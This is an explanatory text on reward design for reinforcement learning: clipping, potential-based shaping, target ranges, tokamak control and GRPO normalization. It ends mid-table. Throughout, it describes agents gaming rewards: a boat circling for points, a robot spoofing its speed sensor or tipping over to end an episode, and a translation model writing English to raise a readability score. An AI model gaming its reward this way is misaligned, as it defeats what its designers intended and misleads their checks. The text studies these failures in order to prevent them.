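Reward clipping became standard through work on Atari games. DeepMind's DQN, a program from 2015 that learned dozens of these games with one set of training settings, replaced every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. Clipping was needed because scores differ so much between games that a learning rate suited to one would disrupt training on another.

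In a one-step problem, clipping would create some ties and otherwise change little. Over a whole game, it changes which policy is best, because the agent adds up the clipped rewards. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) describes the effect in Ms. Pac-Man, where a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600. After clipping, each is worth 1, so two pellets are worth more than the most valuable ghost. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that if all the non-zero rewards are larger than 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximizes how often it is rewarded and ignores the size of the rewards.

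van Hasselt and colleagues compared clipping with a method that leaves the rewards alone and rescales the values the network has to predict. Without clipping, the agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and scored higher. In Time Pilot the opposite happened. The unclipped agent went straight for the mothership, which brings many points and ends the level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved. The clipped agent scored more in the long run, partly because both agents discounted rewards so steeply that they looked only a dozen or so seconds ahead. Over 57 games the unclipped method did at least as well in 32. Its median advantage was 0.4% and its mean advantage 34%, so a few games made most of the difference.

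Clipping has still been hard to beat. Sullivan and colleagues trained PPO on the same 57 games and added several techniques for coping with large rewards, including symlog applied to the critic's predictions. Without clipping, these techniques recovered most of the performance that clipping gives, but they did slightly worse than clipping alone. A plausible reason, given in *Return-based Scaling* (2021), is that collecting many rewards regardless of their size happens to suit many Atari games. Game designers scatter points along the path they want players to follow, but the designer of a delivery robot can't assume that rewards will mark the intended path in the same way.

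For agents that need to distinguish large rewards from small ones, *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that later Atari systems usually compressed the predicted values and left the rewards unclipped. This is generally the better option when the only problem is scale. A cap belongs in the reward only if exceeding it really has no extra value, for example if delivering at 3 m/s is worth no more than delivering at 1.5 m/s. The higher speed may be worth more when the parcel is urgent medicine, but the cap gives the robot no incentive to exceed 1.5 m/s.

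### When effort moves to another term

Capping one term raises the relative importance of all the others. Suppose the designer also gives a reward of 5 for each barcode scan, so that the robot records its handovers, and the robot can scan the same parcel once a second while standing still. Under the original formula nobody would notice the mistake, because driving at 6 m/s yields 10.80 per second and scanning yields 5. With the cap in place, driving yields at most 4.05 per second, so standing still and scanning one parcel repeatedly brings the robot the most reward.

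The loophole existed before the cap but went unnoticed because another behaviour earned more reward. After adding a cap, the designer should compare the outcomes by hand again, especially for terms that are still uncapped.

### Collecting a capped reward for ever

A cap limits how much reward the robot can earn per second, but not how many seconds it can keep earning. Even without the scanning bonus, an hour of driving in circles around the yard at 1.5 m/s earns 14,580. If a handover means standing still for a minute, the robot loses 243 in reward with each delivery. Unless the designer sets the delivery reward above 243, the best policy is to keep the parcels on board and circle.

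The best-known real case is the boat race mentioned earlier, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent trained on CoastRunners, a game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. It found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. Capping the points for each target would not have helped, because no single hit was worth too much.

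*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) collects older examples. A simulated bicycle rewarded for moving towards its goal rode in small circles, and a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball stood beside it and vibrated.

The designer could cap the total that the speed term can contribute in an episode. The robot's original term, 3v per second, amounts to 3 per metre, so for a delivery 600 metres away the cap could be 1,800. Circling after that earns nothing more, but the cap also removes the incentive to drive fast. A robot with one parcel and an hour to spend earns the full 1,800 whether it drives at 1.5 m/s and parks or takes the whole hour. It will take the hour, driving at 0.17 m/s, because the slow trip loses only 20 to shocks instead of 180. It could also cover its 600 metres in the yard, because the formula has no term for direction. The policy also needs the running total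 as an input, since the same action earns something before the limit and nothing after it. Resetting the cap for each parcel rewards speed again, but the robot can then earn more by repeatedly marking a parcel as delivered.

The other answer, potential-based reward shaping, pays for progress and takes the payment back when the agent retreats. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. Each step from s to s′ then earns

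F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

With a potential-based term, a loop that returns to its starting point earns almost nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding such a term never changes which policy is optimal. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) restates this result and its converse, that no other form of added reward can guarantee this without further knowledge of the environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that the classical guarantee covers a potential that stays fixed during training.

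Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared the two kinds of bonus in small grid worlds where an agent with a limited view has to find the one gap in a wall or a line of lava. Their naive bonus rewarded every move toward the goal and did not penalize moves away from it. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever was worth about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. No agent learned the task in 20 training runs with this bonus.

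Under the theorem, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged even when that policy is bad, so adding shaping to the capped formula would leave the robot circling the yard. The designer has to replace the speed term with the potential instead. Suppose Φ is −3 for each metre left to the customer's door, with no discounting. A lap of the yard now earns no reward and incurs a shock penalty of 0.45 per second. But the reward for the trip is 1,800 at any speed, so the designer also needs a time penalty. If that is 0.45 per second, the total penalty per metre is 0.45/v + 0.2v, which is lowest at 1.5 m/s. On the smoother floor the best speed rises to 2.1 m/s, so it is less steady than under the hard cap.

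The guarantee requires a potential of zero at every end state, including the bad ones, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also explains. If a robot topples over in its first second and ends its shift, its potential rises from −1,800 to 0 and it collects 1,800 at once. A robot that makes the delivery collects the same amount along the way but loses 180 for time and 180 for shocks. Falling over is therefore the better policy unless the delivery itself earns more than 360.

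Even with a proper reward for reaching the goal, this rule can mislead an agent early in training. In the lava world, a step into the lava from halfway along the route earned about +0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step towards the goal earned only about +0.12. The totals even out over an episode, but an untrained agent hasn't learned that yet. Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that a potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training and did not speed up learning. A potential based on the shortest walkable path did speed up learning in the lava world, but in the world with the plain wall, some runs got stuck in loops when the agent's view was narrow. That potential also requires a map of the obstacles, which the delivery robot's designer would have to supply for every route.

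## Paying for a target range instead of for more

A cap limits a feature on one side only. The gap between the robot and the person ahead can be too small as well as too large, so it needs a target range.

### Bounds, margin and curve

Much research code for simulated robots defines target ranges with a function named tolerance(). Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, described it alongside a set of benchmark tasks, and Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020), in *dm_control*, cover the larger software package that grew around them. The function takes a feature and returns a number between 0 and 1. The designer chooses four settings:

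- the bounds, a lower and an upper value between which the function returns 1;
- the margin, a distance outside the bounds over which the output falls (without a margin it drops straight to 0);
- the value at the margin, which is the output at exactly that distance;
- the curve along which the output falls.

Let d be the distance from the interval, m the margin and p the value at the margin. The table applies three curves to the delivery robot, with the bounds set to its intended speed range of 0.9 to 1.5 m/s. The last column gives the slope at standstill after the term is multiplied by 4.5. This slope is the incentive for a parked robot to start moving.

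| Curve outside the bounds | Output at 0.6 m/s | At 0.3 m/s | At standstill | Slope at standstill (× 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian, p^((d/m)²), with m = 0.6 and p = 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.29 |
| Lorentzian, 1/(1 + (1/p − 1)(d/m)²), with m = 0.6 and p = 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.047 | 0.45 |
| Linear, 1 − d/m, with m = 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 5.0 |

The Gaussian and the Lorentzian never reach zero. The Lorentzian has the longer tail, so it still gives some guidance far from the target range. The benchmark's swimming task uses a curve of this type to lead a simulated swimmer to its target. The linear curve gives much stronger guidance within its margin and none beyond it.

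Several of the benchmark's tasks set only a floor. A one-legged hopper earns its reward for standing by raising its torso to a minimum height, and a two-legged walker's standing reward has a similar term. Setting the upper bound of tolerance() to infinity produces this behaviour, so a body that rises far above the minimum loses no reward. The use of tolerance() therefore doesn't show that a feature has a limit on both sides. The running reward for the benchmark's cheetah is max(0, min(v/10, 1)), a plain cap at 10 m/s. The tutorial by Tassa and colleagues does contain a two-sided range, in which a many-legged creature has to press a button with a force between 5 and 10 units.

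A range also constrains only its own feature. The benchmark's humanoid has desired speeds of 0, 1 and 10 m/s for standing, walking and running, but it is free to run backwards or sideways. Tassa and colleagues allow this on purpose, but a designer who wanted natural walking would need more reward terms.

### A peak at walking pace

If one value is best, the designer can shrink the interval to a point. A Gaussian term then peaks at that value. For the robot, with the shock term unchanged, the reward could be

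R(v) = 4.5·exp(−(v − 1.2)²/0.18) − 0.2v²

The 0.18 is twice the square of 0.3, so the two edges of the intended range, 0.3 m/s from the peak, earn 61% of the maximum. The marginal reward is

R′(v) = 50(1.2 − v)·exp(−(v − 1.2)²/0.18) − 0.4v

| Speed v (m/s) | Range term | Shock term | R(v) per second | Marginal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
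| 0.6 | 0.61 | −0.07 | 0.54 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.73 | −0.16 | 2.57 | 8.7 |
| 1.19 | 4.50 | −0.28 | 4.21 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.73 | −0.45 | 2.28 | −9.7 |
| 2 | 0.13 | −0.80 | −0.67 | −1.9 |
| 6 | 0.00 | −7.20 | −7.20 | −2.4 |

The optimum is 1.19 m/s, just below the peak because the shock term lowers it slightly. A smoother floor that halves the shocks shifts the optimum by only about 0.005 m/s, whereas it shifted the optima of the tanh and exponential curves by half a metre per second or more. Of the formulas tried so far, this one keeps the robot closest to walking pace.

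The target range also holds the robot at walking pace when another speed would be better. Under the fourth-power damage curve, the robot gets about a sixth less true reward at 1.19 m/s than it would at 1.75 m/s. Rewarding a range assumes that the designer knows where the best value lies, which is a stronger assumption than a cap requires.

A second problem appears during training. At standstill, the marginal reward is 0.02, against 3 in the original linear formula, so a policy that has not yet learned to drive gets almost no signal that moving is better. On a rough floor that doubles the shocks, the reward rises until about 0.04 m/s, falls, and rises again only beyond 0.16 m/s. Training that improves the policy in small steps could therefore leave the robot creeping along at 0.04 m/s, although driving at 1.18 m/s would earn about 3.9 more reward per second.

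Like a capped speed term, a speed range needs protection against an agent collecting reward endlessly, since circling the yard at 1.19 m/s earns about 15,200 an hour.

### Rewards for returning to a set point

Bodies regulate temperature, blood sugar and many other quantities around set points, a process called homeostasis. A designer can imitate it in two ways that look almost the same. Let D(x) = |x − x*| be the distance of a feature from its set point x*. One version charges for the distance itself at every step, −k·D. The other rewards each reduction in distance:

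r = k·(D(before) − D(after))

This is a potential-based reward with −k·D as the potential, so without discounting, the total over an episode is k times the difference between the starting and final distances. It rewards the agent for ending the episode at the set point, but not for staying there earlier. Suppose the robot's speed term took this form, with a set point of 1.2 m/s and k = 4.5. Driving at 1.2 m/s incurs a shock penalty of 0.29 per second, so the best policy would be to stand still until the last second of the shift and then accelerate.

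Discounting changes the result. If γ is the discount factor and the episode has no end, the discounted total is

k·D₀ − k(1 − γ)·(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

which amounts to charging k(1 − γ) per unit of distance at every step. With one step per second and γ = 0.99, the 4.5 shrinks to 0.045. The robot then slows down until its marginal shock penalty, 0.4v, is also 0.045, at 0.11 m/s. To hold it at 1.2 m/s the designer would need a k of at least 48. So it is safer to charge for the distance directly when the agent should stay at the set point, and to keep the reduction form as an extra that helps it get there.

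The designer must also penalize increases in distance from the target. Otherwise the robot can collect endless reward by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up, as with the one-way progress bonuses in the grid worlds.

### How narrow a range: evidence from two tokamaks

The best measurements of range width come from nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained policies in a simulator to control TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. Each policy reads 92 magnetic and electrical sensor values and sets the voltages for 19 control circuits 10,000 times a second. Its handwritten reward has separate terms for errors in the plasma's shape, current and other properties.

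Two settings, named good and bad, convert each error e into a term between 0 and 1:

r(e) = min(1, 2/(1 + 19^u)), where u = (e − good)/(bad − good)

An error no larger than `good` earns 1, and an error equal to `bad` earns 0.1. The default values for shape were `good` = 0.005 and `bad` = 0.05, apparently in metres, judging by the size of the errors. The narrow version used 0 and 0.025. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) used the same curve for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, but with a wider setting of `good` = 0 and `bad` = 8 centimetres. The formula gives the following rewards.

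| Error | Default (0.5 and 5 cm) | Narrow (0 and 2.5 cm) | DIII-D (0 and 8 cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.27 |
| 10 cm | 0.004 | 0.00002 | 0.05 |

Near the target, the narrow version gives a much larger gain for each millimetre of improvement. Ten centimetres away, it gives almost no reward, and its slope is too flat to be useful.

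Tracey and colleagues first tried the settings on an easy task, in which the plasma starts in the desired shape and the policy only has to keep it there. They trained each version five times and report averages with 95% confidence intervals. With the narrow reward, the mean shape error fell 65%, from 0.567 ± 0.221 to 0.201 ± 0.057 centimetres. The error in the plasma current also fell, from 0.353% to 0.238%, though the confidence intervals for current overlap.

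They also tried narrowing the range gradually, reducing `bad` from 0.1 to 0.025 over six million policy updates. The final shape error was 0.490 ± 0.196 centimetres, no clear improvement on the default. They suspect that the critic's predictions could not adapt quickly enough to the changing reward. Older data in the training buffer also retained rewards from earlier settings, and the policy explored less as training went on. Using the final, narrow reward for roughly the last 40% of training did not fix the problem.

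In the harder task, the policy had to create two X-points, places where the field that shapes the plasma vanishes, and then bring them together. Here the narrow settings applied to the error in the X-points' location.

| Training | X-point error (cm) | Shape error (cm) | Current error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default range | 0.669 ± 0.491 | 1.122 ± 1.460 | 0.848 ± 1.710 |
| Narrow range from the start | 1.199 ± 1.102 | 4.536 ± 3.268 | 6.143 ± 4.602 |
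| Default, then more training with the default | 0.541 ± 0.112 | 0.723 ± 0.159 | 0.502 ± 0.423 |
| Default, then more training with the narrow range | 0.289 ± 0.027 | 0.845 ± 0.097 | 0.717 ± 0.624 |

Policies trained on the narrow range from the start usually failed to bring the second X-point to the right place. The reward was almost zero for a misplaced X-point, and remained so when the X-point was slightly closer to its target. The rule for combining the reward terms made this worse because it based the reward mostly on the worst term, which hid progress on the others. With only five runs, the intervals are very wide, and Tracey and colleagues note that a run can succeed if exploration happens to find the right region.

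Training on the wide range and then switching to the narrow one worked best. Extra training alone accounts for part of the gain, so the fair comparison is between 0.541 and 0.289, a 47% reduction. The policies trained this way did slightly worse on shape and current than those that continued with the default, as one would expect when a single term becomes stricter, but these differences aren't statistically significant.

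The results support matching the width of the target range to the distance the policy has to travel. A policy that starts at the target can learn from a narrow range immediately. The results don't show that a sudden switch beats gradual narrowing, because the gradual schedule ran only on the easy task, where exploration hardly mattered, and the two-stage method ran only on the hard one.

The DIII-D controller's designers chose a wide range, although the controller took over when the plasma was already close to its target shape. They also ended a training episode whenever the plasma was more than 16 centimetres off target, where the reward is below 0.006 anyway. Their policies reached 70–80% of the maximum return, which would correspond to an error of 1.1–1.7 centimetres if a single error stayed constant for the whole episode. On the real machine, the newer controllers kept the shape within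 about 1.5 centimetres and the plasma's centre within 1, so in this case the reward earned in simulation was a fair guide to the measured errors.

The range held less well in unfamiliar conditions. In one experiment, an earlier DIII-D controller ran with stronger heating than in the case it had trained on. The plasma's centre stayed on target, but its outer boundary moved much closer to the wall. Subbotin and colleagues changed how the training simulated plasma pressure, and the later controllers performed about equally well at all the pressures tested.

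### Language models told to stay in range

A target range has no effect if the agent doesn't act on it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025; revised February 2026) put two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in charge of simple simulated bodies. In the basic version, the model reads an internal level with a target of 100 and decides how much to eat. Random changes also push the level up or down. The reward penalizes deviations of more than 10 in either direction, and the model sees its reward after each action. Each model played ten runs of 100 steps.

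Both models mostly succeeded at regulating one level, but with two independent levels, both systematically tended to push one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini controlled both levels for about 40 steps and then began to overfeed the second, which was 232 above target by step 96. In another, it raised its consumption by five units at almost every step, even though it only had to stop eating to bring the level down. It ended up eating 325 units at a time, with the level nearly 11,000 above a target of 100.

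Another test had no upper limit but had diminishing returns, so each extra unit of a resource earned less than the one before. The model could divide ten units per step between two resources, and an even split was best. Claude 3.5 Haiku started close to an even split, but in one run it gave everything to the first resource from step 11 on and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. It helped to add a sentence to the prompt saying that balance was beneficial, but some runs still failed in the same way.

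It's hard to say how often these failures happened. Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe them as systematic but give no failure rates, and their tables show runs selected to illustrate each pattern. They also did no training on the reward, so their experiment can't show that a range-shaped reward fails under optimization. A policy trained on such a reward would lose return with every mouthful beyond the target range.

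Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations. The models may default to maximizing when they are unsure, or they may copy the pattern of their own recent actions. The run of 15, 20, 25, 30 looks more like continuing a number series than pursuing a reward, because the reward was falling throughout. Whatever the cause, a designer who states a range in a prompt should also limit the action, for instance by refusing any meal above ten units.

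### Sitting at the cheapest edge

The range term is constant inside the target range, so the other terms decide where the policy settles. Suppose the robot's reward is 4.5 times tolerance() with bounds of 0.9 and 1.5 m/s, minus the shock term. Driving slower reduces shocks and doesn't lower the range term until the speed falls below 0.9, so the robot slows to at least 0.9. With the Gaussian margin from the first table, it slows slightly more, to 0.89. The pilot runs averaged 1.2 m/s, and the designer may have thought of 0.9 as an occasional slow stretch. The true reward at 0.9 is about 21% lower than at 1.2.

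The cheaper edge of the range depends on conditions. A building with a permitted range of 20–24 °C would tend towards 20 °C in winter, which reduces heating costs, and towards 24 °C in summer, which reduces cooling costs.

Imprecise control hides the problem. If the robot's speed varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s and the range has hard edges, an average near 0.9 would put half of its readings outside, and the best average is 1.19. If better motor control cuts the variation to 0.05, the best average falls to 1.05. An upgrade that seems purely beneficial thus moves the robot towards the edge. (A more capable policy may also spend effort on making certain that it stays in range.)

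The tokamak results show something similar. Under the default settings, any shape error below 0.5 centimetres earned full reward, and the error settled at 0.567. The narrow version gave full reward only at zero error, so reducing the error below 0.5 centimetres still increased the reward. It also steepened the slope, however, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

The obvious correction is to use a peak instead of a plateau, as in the Gaussian formula that held the robot at 1.19 m/s. If the designer doesn't want to choose one best value, the plateau should contain only values that would be acceptable all the time. The 5th percentile of the pilot speeds is a poor lower bound because people accepted it as part of a mix of speeds. If every value in the range is equally good, the designer should want the robot to stay at whichever edge takes the least effort.

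### Gambling and giving up far from the target

A Gaussian curve bends upwards in its tails, which for the robot's range term lie below 0.9 and above 1.5 m/s. Where a reward curve bends upwards, a mixture of two values can give a higher average reward than their average value does.

Suppose a weak battery limits the robot to an average of 0.5 m/s. Driving steadily at that speed earns 0.25 per second after shocks. Standing still half the time and driving at 1.0 m/s the other half earns 1.70, ignoring any penalty for stopping and starting. So the robot alternates between stopping and driving, although the designer would surely have preferred the steady pace. When outcomes are random and a policy can't reach the range reliably, the reward also favours a small chance of landing in it over a certain but modest improvement.

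A curve that is straight or bends downwards removes this incentive. With the linear curve from the first table, the steady robot earns 2.45 per second and the lurching one 2.15, because lurching no longer gains anything on the slope and loses a little to the flat top and the shocks. But a linear curve that stops at zero has a corner at its margin, and beyond that corner the same incentive returns. The margin therefore needs to include every state the policy might reasonably reach.

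Far outside the range, a policy may also stop trying. Fang, Zha and Di (2025), in *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, trained language models to predict from service alerts how long disruptions to New York's public transport would last. Half of the disruptions ended within 13 minutes, but the longest took more than 62 hours. They compared a reward of 1 for any prediction within a tolerance δ with a graded version,

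r = max(0, 1 − (e/δ)^α)

where e is the error in minutes and α sets the shape. At α = 1 the reward falls in a straight line, and as α grows it approaches the all-or-nothing version. They used algorithms of the GRPO type, so if every answer to an alert misses the window, all of them earn zero and comparing them gives no signal about which miss was closest.

The all-or-nothing reward made training unstable and reduced performance. With the graded reward, the share of predictions within five minutes of the truth was 35% higher, in relative terms, than with the strongest baseline. Ordinary regression models still had lower average errors. Fang and colleagues fitted those models directly to squared error, which gave the models an advantage on that measure. But one would also expect this result from a reward that penalizes a prediction three hours off no more than one just outside the window.

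Depending on the task, designers can deal with this by starting episodes near the target, as in the easy tokamak task, or by training on a wide range and narrowing it later. They can also use a long-tailed curve, which gives some guidance everywhere but also rewards the robot wherever it stands. With the Lorentzian curve above, a parked robot earns 0.21 per second, or about 760 an hour. A potential-based progress term provides guidance without this steady reward.

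Replacing the curve with a penalty on distance, −k·D, gives a steady slope at any distance, but it makes the reward negative. If the episode can end early, the agent may then score higher by ending it. Suppose a robot is stuck in mud at 0.2 m/s, and each second it is penalized 1 point per m/s of distance from a target of 1.2 m/s. It loses 3,600 points over an hour-long shift, but if it tips itself over and ends the shift, it loses nothing more. The DIII-D reward avoided this problem because it was never negative. Ending an episode at the 16-centimetre limit could only forfeit reward, so the policy had a reason to stay close.

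### Holding the reading in range

The robot probably measures its speed by counting wheel turns. If it wedges itself against a kerb and spins its wheels, the sensor can report a steady 1.2 m/s while the parcel stays still. This would also score well on the shock term, since a stationary parcel receives no shocks. An agent could exploit the same sensor under the original formula, but the highest reward would come from a reading of 6 m/s, which anybody checking the logs would notice. With a target range, the highest reward comes from a reading that looks normal, so an alarm for extreme values won't catch the false reading.

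A range, like a cap, has to apply to each reading and not to the average. In the button example from the tutorial by Tassa and colleagues, the creature observes the force averaged over 25 short simulation steps, but its reward counts the individual steps on which the force is between 5 and 10. A leg that hammered the button with alternating forces of 0 and 15 would get no reward, but it would be rewarded if the range applied to the average, which would be about 7.5.

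A second measurement that the robot's wheels can't influence, such as position from a ceiling camera, would help. The reward would then use whichever of the two measured speeds is further from 1.2 m/s, and a large difference between them would be reason enough to raise an alarm.

Training in simulation is a cleaner solution, because the program can compute the reward from the simulated state rather than from sensor readings. Tracey and colleagues point out that a reward term doesn't have to be something the real machine can easily measure. Their policy receives only raw sensor values, but its reward depends on the plasma shape in the simulator, so producing misleadingly good readings doesn't increase the reward.

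This moves the risk from the sensor to the simulator. On DIII-D, the newer controllers held the X-point to within about 0.4 centimetres horizontally, but the typical vertical error was 4 centimetres. In training, the reward formula would have given an error that large only 0.37. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the vertical error mainly to differences between the simulated and real plasma, especially in how current is distributed near the plasma's edge, which their training did not control.

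## Putting terms on a common scale and combining them

The units of a feature affect how much it counts in a weighted sum. If the designer recorded the robot's speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second but kept the weight of 3, speed would count 3.6 times as much. Rescaling the terms, also called normalization, removes this dependence on units. The designer must then choose a rule for combining the terms, which determines whether a good score on one can make up for a bad score on another.

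### Four ways to rescale a term

The common methods differ mainly in where their reference numbers come from.

| Method | Formula | Source of the numbers | Score at 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | (v − low)/(high − low) | Limits chosen in advance, such as the motor's 0 and 6 | 1 |
| Pilot statistics | (v − mean)/SD | The pilot runs, with mean 1.2 and standard deviation (SD) 0.2 | 24 |
| Running statistics | (v − mean)/SD | The policy's own recent behaviour | 0 once the policy averages 6 |
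| Per-group standardization | (v − mean)/SD | A few attempts at the same task | Depends on the other attempts |

If the designer uses the pilot percentiles of 0.9 and 1.5 m/s as the fixed range, a speed of 1.5 m/s scores 1 and a speed of 6 m/s scores 8.5. Rescaling doesn't limit the score to 1, so the designer has to cap it separately.

Measuring speed in standard deviations sets no limit either. If z is the number of standard deviations above the pilot mean, then v = 1.2 + 0.2z, and the robot's original reward of 3v − 0.2v² becomes

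R = 3.31 + 0.504z − 0.008z²

This peaks at z = 31.5, or 7.5 m/s. That is above the motor's limit of 6 m/s, so the robot still drives at the limit, where z = 24.

The new units do make the weights easier to judge. In the pilot runs, one standard deviation of speed was worth 0.60 in reward and one standard deviation of the shock term about 0.10, so the formula weighted speed about six times as heavily. A designer who never intended this might drop the old weights and count the two standardized terms equally. Leaving out the constants, the reward is then

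R(v) = v/0.2 − v²/0.48

where 0.48 is the standard deviation of v² in the pilot runs. The best speed is now 1.2 m/s, exactly the pilot average. Over a narrow range, a term's standard deviation is roughly its slope times the standard deviation of speed. Equalizing the standard deviations therefore equalizes the slopes, which cancel at the average.

This has the same effect as raising the shock weight to 1.25, and it is just as fragile when the floor changes. The result also depends on equal weights. If the designer gives standardized speed a weight of 5, the robot drives at 6 m/s again.

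Subtracting the mean also gives every speed below 1.2 m/s a negative score, so a slow robot again has a reason to end its episode early. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean avoids this.

### Statistics that follow the policy

Running statistics need no pilot record, but they also discard the information it contains. Suppose the designer caps the standardized speed at 1. With pilot statistics, this cap stays at 1.4 m/s. With a running mean it starts there, but when the policy averages 1.4, the cap moves to 1.6, and driving faster pays again. If the standard deviation stays at 0.2 and no other term intervenes, the robot reaches 6 m/s after 24 such rounds. (The clipping window in the earlier language-model comparison moved in the same way.)

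The formula with equal weights also has no fixed best speed if its standard deviations come from the policy's recent behaviour. The best speed is then always close to the policy's recent average. With a weight of 1.1 on speed, the best speed is about 10% above the recent average, and the robot reaches the motor's limit in about 17 rounds.

These problems arise when running statistics rescale each term separately or set a ceiling. Dividing the whole return by one positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Pop-Art, which van Hasselt and colleagues compared with reward clipping in Atari games, doesn't either, because it rescales only the values the network predicts.

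The usual practice with PPO has been to divide returns by their running standard deviation. Sullivan and colleagues explain that this amplifies noise when rewards are rare, because the standard deviation is then small. They tested dividing instead by the difference between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, and only when that difference exceeds 1. This helped slightly on Atari games without reward clipping and hurt slightly with clipping. In simulated control tasks, updating the percentiles too quickly could make the returns fall to zero.

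### When a small group turns noise into a signal

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm without a critic described earlier, samples several answers to one prompt and gives each an advantage. This number determines how strongly training makes the answer more or less likely:

A = (r − group mean)/(group SD)

Suppose four answers receive style scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.51. Their mean is 0.505 and their standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1, 1, −1 and 1. Four answers scored 0, 1, 0 and 1 for being wrong or right get exactly the same advantages. A hundredth of a point in style, which may be nothing but noise in the scoring, has become as strong a signal as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. (Software that divides by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation gives ±0.87 in both cases.)

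Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation, as in the formula in *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs. A constant of 0.0001 prevents division by zero but leaves the style advantages at ±0.98. A constant of 0.05 shrinks them to ±0.09, while the advantages for right and wrong answers are still ±0.91. But to choose 0.05, the designer has to know how large a difference in style matters, which normalization was supposed to make unnecessary.

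### Standardizing several rewards separately

The simplest way to combine several rewards is to add them and standardize the sum. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that the most variable reward can then dominate. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the groups are large, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has little effect on training.

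Their method, MO-GRPO, standardizes each reward within the group before adding them:

A = Σ (Rᵢ − group mean of Rᵢ)/(group SD of Rᵢ)

Each of K uncorrelated rewards then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two.

Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into Japanese or Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B raised its Japanese readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually by writing in English. The results for Chinese show how often the same model failed to write in Chinese. In a second version of the experiment, the readability reward included a large penalty for text that wasn't Chinese. The win rates are against the untrained model, with GPT-4o-mini as judge.

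| Training | Not Chinese | Win rate | Not Chinese, with penalty | Win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 50% | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

MO-GRPO did far better than GRPO while the loophole was open, but only slightly better once the penalty closed it. Standardizing the terms separately therefore seems most valuable as protection against undiscovered loopholes.

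Much of the benefit came simply from having a reasonable scale. When Ichihara and colleagues calculated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and kept them fixed, training also avoided reward hacking. This is the same as scaling by pilot statistics. But other translation data had different statistics, which made learning unstable.

Designers don't always want rewards to have equal influence. In another experiment, one reward came from a reward model that favours long answers, and the other rewarded answers within 10% of a reference length. MO-GRPO training left Llama's scores on both almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for two conflicting goals of equal importance, but acknowledge that equal weights would be a problem for goals such as safety and style.

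Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also standardize each reward separately, then standardize the summed advantages across the whole training batch so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards. They argue that standardizing the summed reward, as GRPO does, loses information. Suppose there are two answers and two pass/fail tests, and one answer fails both. GRPO gives advantages of ±0.71 whether the other answer passes one test or both. Summing the separately standardized rewards gives ±0.71 if it passes one and ±1.41 if it passes both.

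In a test on calling software tools, averaged over five runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B did modestly better with GDPO than with GRPO. Its accuracy was 32.8% instead of 30.2%, and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time instead of 76.3%. Other researchers had proposed a simpler fix for a different problem, which was to remove the division by the standard deviation. With that fix, the model used the correct format 0% of the time.

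But separate standardization also makes the noise problem worse, as a group of four answers shows.

| Answer | Correctness | Style | Plain sum | Sum after separate standardization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 0.51 | 1.51 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
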